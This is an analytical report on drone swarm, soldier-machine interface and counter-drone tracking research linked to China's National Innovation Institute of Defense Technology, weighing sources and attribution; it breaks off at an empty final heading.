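# Drone swarm and unmanned systems research at China's National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology

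## The institute and its drone research centres

The National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (NIIDT, 国防科技创新研究院) is a research institute in Beijing. It belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the research academy of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In early 2018 it set up two centres, one for artificial intelligence and one for unmanned systems (aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no crew on board). Its publicly reported work includes methods for coordinating several drones, for letting one soldier direct a mixed team of machines, and for tracking other drones.

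AMS dates from 1958, and its core job has been to write doctrine, the internal guidance on how the PLA should fight. In 2017 it also took on a great deal of engineering, a change that Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, describes in China Brief's *China's “New” Academy of Military Science*. A reorganisation under Xi Jinping moved six institutes into the academy from the PLA's general departments, the headquarters bodies that ran the armed forces before his reforms. One of the six was NIIDT, and the others dealt with military medicine, systems engineering, chemical defence, defence engineering and military law. The enlarged academy reports directly to the Central Military Commission, the PLA's highest command body.

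The merger was meant to bring engineers closer to the people who write doctrine. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, one of the academy's best-known texts, had almost nothing on artificial intelligence or robotics, which Wuthnow attributes partly to doctrine writers having little contact with technologists. A drone method from NIIDT now has a short formal path into PLA doctrine, but the path may be longer in practice. Wuthnow's contacts at AMS suggested that its scholars still worked largely within their own communities, at scattered sites, and he found few examples of the institutes working together.

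### The two centres in 2019

The fullest public description of the centres is in Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Allen visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and met leaders of the country's military AI research organisations, among others. He names the Unmanned Systems Research Center, led by Yan Ye, and the Artificial Intelligence Research Center, led by Dai Huadong. Each had over 100 research staff by February 2019, about a year after it was created.

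Allen ranked the two centres among the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organisations in the world, but said private companies had larger ones. SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, had roughly 600 full-time researchers at the time, and Google's subsidiary DeepMind had around 700 staff of all kinds. He did not estimate their budget because Chinese salaries were so much lower that headcount was a poor guide to spending.

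Allen's account mentions swarms only once, in describing the AI centre. Its staff did basic research on machine learning for robotics, "swarm networking", wireless communications and cybersecurity, all of which had civilian and military uses. Allen thought they probably did classified work too. He gives no comparable list for the Unmanned Systems Research Center, and he does not link swarm networking to any particular aircraft, test or publication. The term presumably refers to the links over which drones exchange data, which are only part of what a working swarm needs.

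These names and numbers describe the institute in early 2019. Open sources on its present leaders and internal structure are scarce, so the two directors and the headcounts may be out of date. The growth is plausible, since AMS hired 120 young civilian specialists in 2017 and began a second round of hiring in mid-2018, according to China Brief, which does not break the figure down by institute.

### Which parent: AMS or NUDT

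Allen calls NIIDT a subsidiary of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university in Changsha with its own swarm programme. But Wuthnow lists the institute, by its Chinese name, under AMS, as do Chinese patent records.

The institute's parent body is almost certainly AMS. Wuthnow was writing specifically about the academy's structure and drew on Chinese press reports of the 2017 reorganisation. Allen mentions the parent body only in passing, in a broad survey of Chinese AI policy, and does not argue for it. Wuthnow's account also rules out NUDT as an earlier parent, because it has the institute moving directly from the general departments to AMS.

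It is unknown how NUDT came into Allen's version. The institute and the university have nearly the same English name. Also, Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, whom the Central Military Commission made president of AMS in 2017, had previously been president of NUDT. An outsider who heard about the institute from people who had worked at NUDT could easily have mistaken it for a branch of the university.

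The mistake matters because NUDT also does drone research. In January 2026 Chinese state television credited NUDT with a test in which a single soldier could control more than 200 drones, as Morris, Gao and Cheng report in *PLA Watch* (2026), a newsletter of the Asia Society. A reader who follows Allen in placing NIIDT under NUDT could wrongly credit the test to the institute's centre that studies swarm networking, especially since NIIDT has its own reported work on one soldier directing several machines. Because NIIDT belongs to AMS, the broadcast is evidence about NUDT alone. Such miscrediting is a risk for anyone who compiles a list of Chinese swarm projects from English-language sources, not a documented case.

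Work can also be misattributed within AMS. Peking University's *军事科学院简介* (2021), a short introduction to the academy, lists more than 60 major academic disciplines, six national key laboratories and over 200 military and provincial ones. A drone project that a newspaper credits to "the Academy of Military Sciences" could come from the Systems Engineering Institute or another part of the academy. English translations of NIIDT's name also vary. Wuthnow uses "National Defense S&T Innovation Institute", for example, so a search for one English version will miss work that appears under another. Searching for the Chinese name is safer.

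### What counts as a swarm

Here, a swarm means a group of drones that share information and divide a task among themselves with little human direction. There is no agreed definition, but the main proposals are close to this one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, require that the robots coordinate their actions to pursue a common goal. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, asks whether the drones share an objective and exchange, without human help, information that affects what they do. By his test, drones miles apart can belong to one swarm.

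The number of drones does little to determine whether a group counts as a swarm. Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite would accept two machines, while others want at least 40. A group is not a swarm if its members exchange no information. Fifty drones flown by fifty pilots therefore do not qualify, however close together they fly. If one pilot finds a target, the other drones do nothing until their own pilots hear of it and react. Such a force also needs more people with every aircraft it adds, and armed forces want swarms in large part because they hope to avoid this.

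Light shows are harder to classify because they look so much like real swarms. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chip company Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation, then a world record, and an external computer commanded every one of them. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine*, a US Air Force publication, describes a central system feeding data to each drone as if it were a pixel on a screen. This is precise but inflexible because any change of plan has to come from the centre. In the US test Perdix, by contrast, military aircraft released 103 very small drones that worked out their own paths in the air. The planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, as they would for any aircraft, but none existed, so they had to accept a box of airspace within which the whole group would stay.

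A swarm can look the same as a large group of drones that do not cooperate, whether seen from the ground or on a screen. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concede that it is difficult to tell them apart without knowing the algorithms. Scripted drones may also sense their neighbours well enough to avoid a collision. A more revealing test is to remove a drone or move the target and see whether the remaining drones redistribute the work.

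### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Drones in a swarm can divide up work in several ways, and the method they use determines what an enemy would have to do to break the swarm. Paul Scharre's article *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), which followed his longer report *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), sets out the standard classification of four models. For example, if twelve drones are searching a valley for a truck and one finds it, two must follow the truck while the others keep searching.

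Under central control, every drone sends what it sees to a single planner, which picks the best two and gives each drone its new orders. Because the planner has information from the whole swarm, it can reach a good answer quickly. But it needs a high-capacity link to every drone, and those links can be jammed. If the planner is lost, the drones are no longer coordinated. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a partial remedy in which control passes to a successor by a fixed rule, for example to the drone with the lowest tail number. This works only if the successor has the necessary equipment and software. Scharre adds that even with perfect links, detailed orders from the centre can be out of date by the time they arrive.

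In Scharre's model, the central planner receives feedback from the drones and changes their tasks accordingly. A scripted light show also has a central computer, but it does not fit the model because it runs the same way whatever the drones encounter. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a narrower definition, in which the central controller is itself one of the robots. By that definition, a group whose central controller is a human operator is arguably not a swarm.

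Hierarchical control would split the twelve drones into squads, for example three, each with a leader. The leader nearest the truck assigns two drones from its squad and informs the level above. Because the squad can act on a local decision, a broken link to the top does less damage than under central control. Scharre still lists this among the models that need higher bandwidth, because reports have to travel up the chain and orders down it. Each extra layer adds delay as the group grows, which is why one expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that the model suits small groups. A squad that loses its leader is also cut off until another drone takes over.

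Drones that coordinate by consensus don't need a leader. For example, a drone that finds a truck announces it, the others reply with bids (based perhaps on distance and remaining battery), and the drones with the two best bids go after it. The drones can also decide by voting. The messages are short, so low-bandwidth links are enough, and no single loss disables the group. However, the drones may need several rounds of messages to agree, which takes time. They also depend on radio or a similar link. If jamming splits the group in two, each half can hold its own auction and send its own pair of drones after the same truck.

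In emergent coordination the drones exchange no direct messages, so an enemy has none to jam. Each drone follows simple rules about what it observes, such as keeping a set distance from its neighbours and turning towards any drone that has begun to circle. Flocks of birds work roughly like this. Scharre also mentions stigmergy, in which termites signal indirectly by altering their surroundings and other termites respond to the change. But nobody can be sure beforehand that exactly two drones will follow a truck, for example. It might be five, or none, which is a serious defect for a commander who has to answer for where weapons go. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that even when engineers know precisely what each machine can do, the behaviour of the group becomes extremely hard to predict.

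Real systems can mix these models. A swarm might share data by consensus and follow a leader along its route, or use a central planner until its links fail and then make decisions locally. A published auction algorithm therefore shows how one part of a system could work, but not how the whole system would be run.

### What the sources can prove

The evidence on NIIDT comes from open sources, meaning material that anyone can obtain, and each kind supports a different sort of claim.

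A research paper can show that a method worked under the conditions it describes, which are often simulated. When Ekelhof and Persi Paoli surveyed the field in 2020, most swarm research worldwide was still limited to simulations or controlled tests, where radio links work well even if they would be easy to jam in combat. A patent is weaker evidence of performance, because an applicant can seek to protect an idea without ever building the device. Patents are useful for this report mainly because they name the applicant and carry a date.

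A television broadcast can show real machines in flight, but its makers choose which machines, angles and takes to include. Footage of 200 drones in the air does not show which of Scharre's models coordinates them, if any, or how many operators were off camera. Foreign analysis can supply translation and context that the other sources lack, but it can also lend credibility to a mistake, as Allen's statement about NUDT shows. A claim that appears only in foreign analysis therefore carries less weight than one that a Chinese document also supports.

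This report attributes work to NIIDT only if a source names the institute, in Chinese or in a recognisable English translation. A mention of AMS is not enough, and neither is a resemblance to something the institute is known to study. Where a paper lists NIIDT beside a university or a company, the report credits them jointly. This rule will certainly leave out some of the institute's work, above all anything classified, and we can't tell how much. A looser rule would credit the institute with other organisations' drone research.

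## Methods for coordinating several drones

Sending several drones to several places requires deciding which drone goes where (target assignment) and what path each one takes (path planning). A researcher at NIIDT has co-written a paper on a version of this problem in which a swarm has just lost some of its drones and the remaining drones have to fill the gaps.

### Three drones and three search points

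Suppose drones A, B and C have to search three points, one each. The table gives the flying distances in kilometres.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Drone C | 6 | 5 | 6 |

If each drone flies to its nearest point, A and B both go to point 1, C goes to point 2, and no drone searches point 3. One fix is to let the drones choose in turn from the points still free. If A chooses first and B second, A takes point 1, B has to fly 8 km to point 2, and C takes point 3, for a total of 16 km. If C chooses before B, the total rises to 18 km.

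The best plan sends A to point 2, B to point 1 and C to point 3, for a total of 13 km. A flies 2 km further than it would to its nearest point, but this shortens B's flight by 5 km. Taking turns in the order B, A, C would have produced the same plan, but the rule doesn't specify that order.

In general, if $c_{ij}$ is the distance from drone $i$ to point $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 when drone $i$ goes to point $j$ and 0 otherwise, the task is to

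$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}x_{ij}, \quad \text{with } \sum_j x_{ij}=1 \text{ for every drone and } \sum_i x_{ij}=1 \text{ for every point.}$$

If each drone must go to a different location, there are six ways to assign three drones to three locations and more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten drones to ten. When the distances are known and don't change, exact methods such as the Hungarian algorithm quickly find the best plan, even for large groups, without checking every plan.

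In practice the distances depend on the paths. Suppose an air-defence site forces A to make a 4 km detour on the way to point 2 or point 3. The 13 km plan becomes 17 km long, and the best choice is to send A to point 1, B to point 2 and C to point 3, for a total of 16 km. A planner that first fixes the assignment from straight-line distances will miss this. It also has to redo both calculations whenever a target or a threat moves. *Dynamic Target Assignment and Cooperative Decision-Making for UAV Swarms*, a paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology, also criticizes methods that separate the two steps, saying they work well when the situation is static and fully known but become brittle when targets move and the drones' observations are uncertain.

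### Learning both decisions together

One alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several decision-makers together by trial and error, with rewards for what they achieve. Qie, Shi and colleagues (2019) used it in *Joint Optimization of Multi-UAV Target Assignment and Path Planning* to assign targets and plan paths at the same time. *Distributed Machine Learning for UAV Swarms* (2023) summarises their scenario as a swarm flying to an area with scattered targets and fixed threat zones that the drones must not enter.

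They trained the drones with an algorithm called MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which gives each drone two neural networks. The first, the actor, turns what drone $i$ observes into an action, $a_i=\mu_i(o_i)$. The second, the critic, exists only for training. It estimates how much reward will follow, and unlike the actor it receives the full situation $x$ and the actions of all $N$ drones:

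$$Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N).$$

After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(x',a_1',\dots,a_N'),$$

which is the reward the drone has just received plus the estimated value of the new situation $x'$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prime on $Q_i'$ marks a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting too fast. Training then adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

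The critic needs the other drones' actions as input because those drones are learning too. If drone A flies to point 1, the result may be good on one attempt and bad on the next, depending on whether drone B also went there. A critic given only A's action cannot distinguish this variation from random noise. After training, the engineers can discard the critic, and each drone chooses its actions using only its actor.

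A reward for such a problem would typically rise as the drones come closer to covering every target, and fall when one hits another or enters a threat zone. Drones trained on this reward learn to spread out over the targets without a separate assignment step, because bunching up yields a low reward.

The main attraction of a trained network is speed. Qie and colleagues argued that recalculating the best answer takes too long when the surroundings keep changing. With a trained network, most of the computing is done before take-off, and they wrote that theirs was simple enough to guarantee real-time decisions. In flight it needs only the locations of the drones, the targets and the threat areas, but each drone must still get a good deal of information about its companions from radio links or its own sensors.

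The library record for Qie and colleagues' article lists six authors but not their employers, so this report uses the article to explain the method and does not count it as NIIDT work. Other parts of the PLA study the same algorithms. In *Optimization methods in fully cooperative scenarios*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed multi-agent reinforcement learning for teams with a common goal. Several of these researchers gave a Beijing research centre under the PLA's Unit 32178 as their address.

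### Filling the gaps after losses

*Multi-UAV Redeployment Optimization Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Geng and colleagues, 2023) studied what a swarm should do when it loses some of its drones. Four of the five authors worked at Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing. The fifth, Jilong Zhong, listed his address as "Defense Innovation Institute, Academy of Military Science". This is almost certainly a shortened English name for NIIDT, since none of the other five institutes that joined AMS in 2017 had a similar remit. Because the first author was from Beihang and only one author was from the institute, the paper is better evidence of NIIDT's participation in joint research than of what it can do alone.

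The mission is to watch seven separate areas. Each area is divided into hexagons with one drone per hexagon, and each group of six drones has a leader, which makes 42 drones in all. The simulation destroys some of them. Local destruction removes drones near a randomly chosen point, as a missile or a jammer might, and random destruction removes individual drones anywhere. If a leader is lost, a follower takes over. The surviving drones must then move to cover as much of the mission area as possible, as soon as possible, while keeping a safe distance apart and maintaining a minimum level of coverage in every area.

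Each of the seven groups, rather than each drone, is a learning agent in this system. Each agent observes its own last three moves and a grid $S_t$ of the whole map, which has a 1 in every hexagon with a working drone and a 0 elsewhere. It then proposes one move from one hexagon to another, which can be in a different group's area. The software carries out the best of the seven proposals, updates the grid and repeats the process. It also determines when to stop.

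The reward depends on how much coverage is missing and for how long. Wu and colleagues build it from the integral

$$\int\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon_{tot}(\tau)}{\varepsilon_0}\right)d\tau,$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the area covered before the attack and $\varepsilon_{tot}(\tau)$ the area covered at time $\tau$. If the swarm covers 80% of its original area for an hour, the integral grows by 0.2. A slow repair therefore scores worse than a fast one that ends with the same coverage. A learner that maximises its reward ought to drive this quantity down, so it should enter with a minus sign, which the printed formula appears to omit. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because a program that rewarded lost coverage would not have produced the results below.

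Each agent learns to score moves with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run value of an action. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\vartheta$ to reduce the squared error over a batch of $b$ remembered moves:

$$L(\vartheta)=\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(y_k-Q_m(S,mov;\vartheta)\right)^2,\qquad y=R+\delta\max_{mov'}Q_m(S',mov';\vartheta^-).$$

This follows the same logic as the critic in MADDPG. The target $y$ is the reward $R$ plus the discounted value of the best next move, and $\vartheta^-$ is an older copy of the parameters.

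Seven agents trained separately in this way could each become good at serving their own group and poor at serving the swarm. Wu and colleagues therefore combine them with QMIX, an existing algorithm that feeds the groups' scores into a further network and produces one score for the whole swarm:

$$Q_{tot}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_7;S),\qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_m}\ge 0 \text{ for every group } m.$$

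The condition on the right means that a higher score for one group can never lower the score of the swarm. If each group picks its highest-scoring move, the combination therefore has the highest joint score. The mixing network enforces this condition by using only non-negative weights, which other small networks generate from the current grid. All the networks are trained together, so a group's scores come to reflect what its moves are worth to the whole swarm. However, the mixing network cannot represent every case in which the value of one group's move depends on what another group does at the same moment, as A's best point depended on B's in the small example. Moving one drone at a time avoids much of this difficulty.

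### What the simulation showed

In the main test, the attack destroyed 11 of the 42 drones, including all six in one group. Coverage dropped from 770.59 to 615.02 square kilometres. After redeployment it rose to 732.31, 95% of the original figure and above the researchers' threshold of 714. The remaining 31 drones could cover nearly as much area because neighbouring drones' fields of view had overlapped, and spreading the drones out reduced that overlap.

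If the map coordinates are in kilometres, as the areas imply, one drone flies about 66 km to reach the destroyed group's area, which takes almost 80 minutes at the assumed speed of 50 km/h. The software also selects each move only after the previous one finishes. Wu and colleagues print six moves from a longer list. These add up to about 205 km, or roughly four hours if the drones fly one at a time. A real swarm would presumably send them all at once, but coverage would then change differently from how it did when the networks were trained.

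Wu and colleagues compared QMIX with a DQN that lacked the mixing network and with a cooperative game, in which the players look for an arrangement that suits the group. The game method appears to come from earlier work on fleet maintenance that two of the five authors had helped write. Training ran for 100,000 simulated missions, and the networks were tested on the same ten cases every 100 missions. The plain DQN learned faster for the first 17,000 missions, but QMIX then overtook it and reached a higher level after 20,000. Across three patterns of destruction and three swarm sizes, QMIX covered more area and finished the redeployment sooner than the other two methods. The time needed to compute a plan, in seconds, was as follows:

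| Drones | QMIX | DQN | Cooperative game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 44.8 |
| 42 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 70.3 |
| 54 | 32.8 | 32.1 | 120.4 |

Unlike the two learning methods, the cooperative game slows down badly as the swarm grows. Half a minute would be far too long for avoiding a collision, but it matters little for flights that take an hour. However, the training computer had a high-end desktop processor and four graphics cards, which is much more computing power than a small drone carries.

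These results support only the claim that mixing the groups' scores gave better plans than not mixing them, on problems drawn from the same random generator as the training problems. Wu and colleagues' comparison does not establish their claim that the plans are globally optimal, because it tested QMIX only against two other approximate methods. An exact solver would have been a much harder test, and may well have been practical for 30 to 54 drones. A comparison with a simple rule, such as filling each gap with the nearest drone that can be spared, would have shown how much the learning contributes.

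The method that Wu and colleagues call "distributed" throughout is close to central control in Scharre's terms, and shares its weakness to jamming. Every group's agent receives the grid for the entire swarm, and the mixing network then needs all seven scores in one place before any drone moves. They describe feeding the state of the whole swarm into the algorithm and sending the resulting plan back to the groups. QMIX allows drones to train with shared information and then act on local information, as in MADDPG, but this version does not use it that way.

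Jamming is also the crudest part of the simulation. A drone that flies out of communication range counts as destroyed, so the model leaves out drones that still work but cannot report, and messages that arrive late or out of date. It also omits wind and any limit on fuel or battery, although some of the drones have to fly 60 km or more. The enemy strikes once and does not react to the new layout. Everything ran in Python, with no real aircraft.

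### The institute's patents

In October 2023 Emilie Stewart surveyed Chinese drone-swarm patents for the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research centre. Of 493 patent records, 371 met her criteria. One invention can produce several records, such as an application and later a granted patent, and Stewart counted 26 distinct inventions from the PLA. Her chart appears to credit ten of them to NUDT and three to NIIDT. These counts do not show what the three inventions are or whether any of them deals with assigning targets and planning paths, since a swarm patent can instead cover radio links, launching or the operator's controls.

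Only one of the 26 patents in the survey introduced a new learning method, and it came from the Army Engineering University, another PLA school, so NIIDT's patents in the survey contain no new way of training drones. The paper by Wu and colleagues similarly applies known algorithms to a new problem. A force can still field trained drones using existing training methods.

In a 2025 report summarised by The Washington Times (2025), Stewart and the analyst John Chen found that China's defence industry had built many prototypes and demonstrators for swarms and for teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. They saw no public evidence that any had become fully operational in the PLA's regular units.

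The 2023 count covers only public records, so it omits the defence patents that China keeps secret. The true PLA total is therefore higher than 26 by an unknown amount, and the missing inventions are likely to be the ones with the most direct military use.

The survey could also have missed inventions because Stewart searched for 无人机群, which joins the word for drone (无人机) to a character meaning group (群). Chinese engineers also commonly write 无人机集群, with an extra character in the middle, and a search for the exact shorter phrase does not match the longer one. The longer form appears in the Chinese title of *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), a review of how jamming, sensor errors and weather disrupt swarms. The survey could have found an invention described with the longer form only if the shorter one also appeared in the searched text.

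PLA institutions probably use the longer form too. *State Intellectual Property Office of China Releases National University of Defense Technology* (Global IP News, October 2025) lists an NUDT application for a method by which a drone "cluster", the usual literal translation of 集群, hunts several targets together. The application is too recent for Stewart's survey, but her search could have missed earlier ones with the same wording. If NUDT and NIIDT prefer different terms, the apparent ratio of ten inventions to three partly reflects that difference in vocabulary.

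## Controlling mixed drone teams and tracking other drones

The planning methods described so far start with a set mission and known positions. In the field, a person has to give the machines their orders, and a person or system has to locate other aircraft. NIIDT has contributed to published research on both problems.

### The helmet and the glove

In the summer of 2023, an official documentary for the PLA's 96th anniversary presented the Integrated Intelligent Interaction System, which lets one infantry soldier direct several machines. The state-run Global Times described it in English in *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (2023). The soldier wears a glove that detects hand gestures and a helmet with an augmented-reality display, which lays information over the view ahead. The system works with small portable rotary drones, birdlike flapping-wing drones, and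 tracked ground vehicles. The documentary showed soldiers using it to scout, send drones to attack, and find a way through difficult terrain.

Global Times also reported that basic-level units, the PLA's lower formations, were trying out the system. It didn't say how many units were involved or give any results, so the trial could have been anything from a demonstration to months of regular use.

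Global Times does not explain how a soldier directs an order to one machine among several. The soldier might pick one on the helmet display, or one gesture might go to all of them. A rotary drone can stop and hover, but most flapping-wing drones have to keep moving to stay up, so software probably has to translate "stop" into something different for each type. Global Times also does not say who chooses a target or approves an attack.

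### From a gesture to a flight command

In *Online Hand Gesture Detection and Recognition for UAV Motion Planning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe one such link in detail. They built a data glove and used it to guide a single drone through cluttered surroundings. The paper lists NIIDT, as part of AMS, alongside East China University of Science and Technology in Shanghai and an AI centre in Tianjin.

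The glove has six motion sensors, one on each fingertip and one on the back of the hand. Each measures acceleration and rotation along three axes, giving 36 signals in all. The glove sends its readings to a computer by Bluetooth or cable, and the computer keeps the most recent stretch in memory. If the fingers are rotating fast enough and enough time has passed since the last gesture, the software extracts that stretch as a possible command, such as "left".

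It then filters out noise and small tremors, and reduces each signal to its variance over the $f$ readings in the stretch:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{f}\sum_{t=1}^{f}(x_t-\bar{x})^2.$$

The variance is near zero for a finger that stays still and large for one that moves sharply. It does not record the direction of movement, so two gestures that mirror each other would look nearly the same. The gestures presumably have to differ in which fingers move or how strongly.

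Two classifiers process these numbers in turn. The first detects whether the movement was a gesture, and the second identifies which of ten gestures it was. The computer converts the gesture "left" into a waypoint, a position for the drone to fly to, and sends it to the flight controller in a standard message format. As the drone flies there, one camera tracks its position and another maps its surroundings, and the wearer receives this information.

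In live use the system recognised 92% of gestures correctly. If errors are independent, it would recognise all five commands in a five-command route only about two-thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues also designed two-part commands, with an opening gesture before the one for direction, to make accidental orders less likely.

The classifiers took an average of 7.5 milliseconds, but the total time averaged about three seconds. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 15 metres in that time, which is too far for the wearer to steer it around a tree. In Lu and colleagues' design, the wearer chooses the direction and timing, and the drone's planning software avoids obstacles. The wearer could gesture at any time without waiting for an on-screen prompt, which cut about eight seconds from a complex flight.

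The training data came from ten volunteers with an average age of 25, who stood with one arm held level and repeated each gesture on cue. A soldier who is running or lying behind a wall will move differently, so the 92% result may not apply.

If the AMS glove is about as slow, one soldier could not steer a mixed team by hand, because four machines taking turns would each get a new instruction only every 12 seconds. The soldier would have to give each machine a goal, such as a building to search, or give the whole group one order, and leave the movements to software. The Global Times phrase "simultaneously control" could describe either arrangement.

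### Who built the system

Global Times credits the Integrated Intelligent Interaction System to AMS and cites Xie Xin, a researcher there, but names no institute within the academy. Xie is not one of the glove paper's seven authors, and the paper describes neither a helmet nor a team of machines.

There is some reason to suspect NIIDT. The glove paper was published six months before the documentary. One of its authors, Ye Yan, has the same name, in Western order, as Yan Ye, the head of the institute's Unmanned Systems Research Center in Allen's 2019 account. They may well be the same person, but the shared name does not prove it.

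Later glove research also points to other organisations. *A Two-Stage Real-Time Gesture Recognition Framework for UAV Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shares four authors with the earlier paper, including Ye Yan. Its library record lists affiliations with a military medical academy and the Intelligent Game and Decision Laboratory, but not NIIDT. The cataloguer may have listed the medical academy after confusing two similar names, or a different part of AMS may also have been working on gloves. NIIDT could therefore plausibly have built the system, but this can't be shown.

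The 2024 glove recognized 15 gestures, three static and 12 moving, with 98.27% accuracy on people whose gestures it had not trained on. That is a good sign for a device that many soldiers would share. But Zhang and colleagues got this figure from cross-validation, which splits a set of gesture data into training and test parts, so it does not show that their glove would beat the earlier glove's 92% in live flight.

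### Steering by brain signals

Militaries are interested in controlling drones with eye movements and brain signals partly because gestures occupy a hand that a soldier may need for a weapon. Papers on either method that name NIIDT are hard to find, and there may be none in public. The PLA has one known patent application for steering drones by brain signals, but its connection to NIIDT is unconfirmed, so it is not counted here as the institute's work.

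A similar application, *Brain-computer integrated intelligent control method and technology of unmanned aerial vehicle* (2018), comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does defence research but is outside the PLA. In the system it describes, electrodes on the scalp pick up two kinds of signal. One appears when the operator looks at a flickering light. Activity in the visual parts of the brain follows the rate of the flicker, so the software can tell which light the operator is looking at. The other appears when the operator imagines moving. The operator blinks to switch between the two, and a computer turns the result into a flight command. The inventors warned that a one-second delay could crash the drone, and their outdoor test course included a gap 3.5 metres wide.

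Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology moved the idea closer to military scouting in *Remote Brain-controlled Unmanned Aerial Vehicle System*. Eight volunteers completed an average of 95% of a navigation task in about 100 seconds. This is promising for one drone, but a mixed team needs many more distinct commands. *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm* lists a small number of commands, inaccurate decoding and poor performance on new users among the main weaknesses of brain control. It addresses them by combining signals from several people, whereas an army wants one soldier to control many machines.

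### The 2023 Anti-UAV challenge

Small drones are hard to find by radar because they reflect little of the signal and fly erratically, so researchers also look for them with cameras. NIIDT helped to organise a public competition in this field, the 3rd Anti-UAV Workshop and Challenge (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone). *The 3rd Anti-UAV Workshop & Challenge* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Three of its 22 authors, including the first author, Jian Zhao, list NIIDT as an affiliation. The others came from Alibaba, Tsinghua University, the National University of Singapore, the University of Amsterdam and elsewhere.

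These people set the task and supplied the videos, but other teams built the trackers, so the scores below don't measure NIIDT's own ability to track drones. About 76 teams took part, and around 20 submitted final results in March 2023.

The contest used 600 thermal infrared videos. Thermal cameras register heat, so they work at night, but a distant drone may appear as only a few warm pixels, with no colour to distinguish it. The organisers released 200 fully labelled videos for training, the first time they had provided a training set, and kept 200 for each of two tests. In Track 1, the software received a box around the drone in the first frame and had to follow it. In Track 2, it received no box and had to detect whether a drone was present. In both tracks, it had to report an empty result whenever the drone was out of sight.

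The score depends on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A two-pixel sideways error gives an IoU of 0.96 for a box 100 pixels wide but 0.67 for one 10 pixels wide, so it is harder to score well on distant drones even when the software finds them.

For a video of $T$ frames, let $v_t$ be 1 when the drone is visible in frame $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be 1 when the software reports no drone. If the drone is visible in $T^*$ frames, the score is

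$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v_t\,\text{IoU}_t+(1-v_t)\,p_t\big]-0.2\left(\frac{1}{T^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t\,p_t\right)^{0.3}.$$

The first part gives credit for overlap when the drone is visible and for an empty result when it isn't. The second part is a penalty for reporting no drone when one is visible, and the exponent of 0.3 makes it rise steeply at first. If the drone is visible throughout, the penalty is 0.05 for reporting it absent in 1% of frames and 0.10 for reporting it absent in 10%. Software that averages 0.8 overlap in the remaining 90% would then score 0.72 minus 0.10, or 0.62.

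This rule has the questionable side effect of encouraging entrants to guess when they are fairly sure that a drone is somewhere in the picture. Software that loses a visible drone and puts its box on a bird scores nothing for that frame, but it avoids the penalty for an empty result. An air-defence crew might prefer to know that the system has lost its target.

The leading teams scored as follows:

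| Place | Track 1 | Score | Track 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beihang University and Baidu | 0.700 | AMS and the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 0.611 |
| 2 | University of Science and Technology of China | 0.688 | Fudan University | 0.591 |
| 3 | SI Analytics | 0.680 | Beihang University and Baidu | 0.570 |

The Beihang and Baidu team's score dropped from 0.700 to 0.570 without the starting box, though some of the gap may come from the two tracks using different videos. AMS and the Institute of Automation organised the contest and also won Track 2. Zhao and colleagues do not say which AMS institute the winners belonged to, so the win cannot be attributed to NIIDT.

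### What made the drones hard to follow

Clouds, trees and buildings hid the drones, while birds, kites and balloons resembled them. SI Analytics found that its software missed many drones smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, and nearby objects and camera movement caused both misses and false alarms. The company took third place by combining 12 trained detectors, but had no time to add a tracker to link one frame to the next. Its score was only 0.02 below the winner's, which suggests that finding the drone in each frame was most of the problem.

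Several teams improved their scores a lot by detecting movement. The simplest method subtracts one frame from the next, so that anything still cancels out and a moving drone remains. Fudan's team added a single frame difference and raised its score on its own validation videos from 0.679 to 0.769. The winners of Track 2 used a motion detector modelled on the retina, which raised the score of a small standard detector from 0.536 to 0.613 in their tests.

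Subtraction works badly when the camera moves, because the whole background changes. The team from the University of Science and Technology of China therefore lined up the backgrounds before subtracting, which improved its score from 0.537 to 0.575. Adding detection across the whole image, rather than only around the drone's last position, raised the score to 0.659.

All these scores are from 2023, so they are a poor guide to what trackers can do in late 2026. The organisers planned to reopen the leaderboard to new submissions.

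### The same skill inside a swarm

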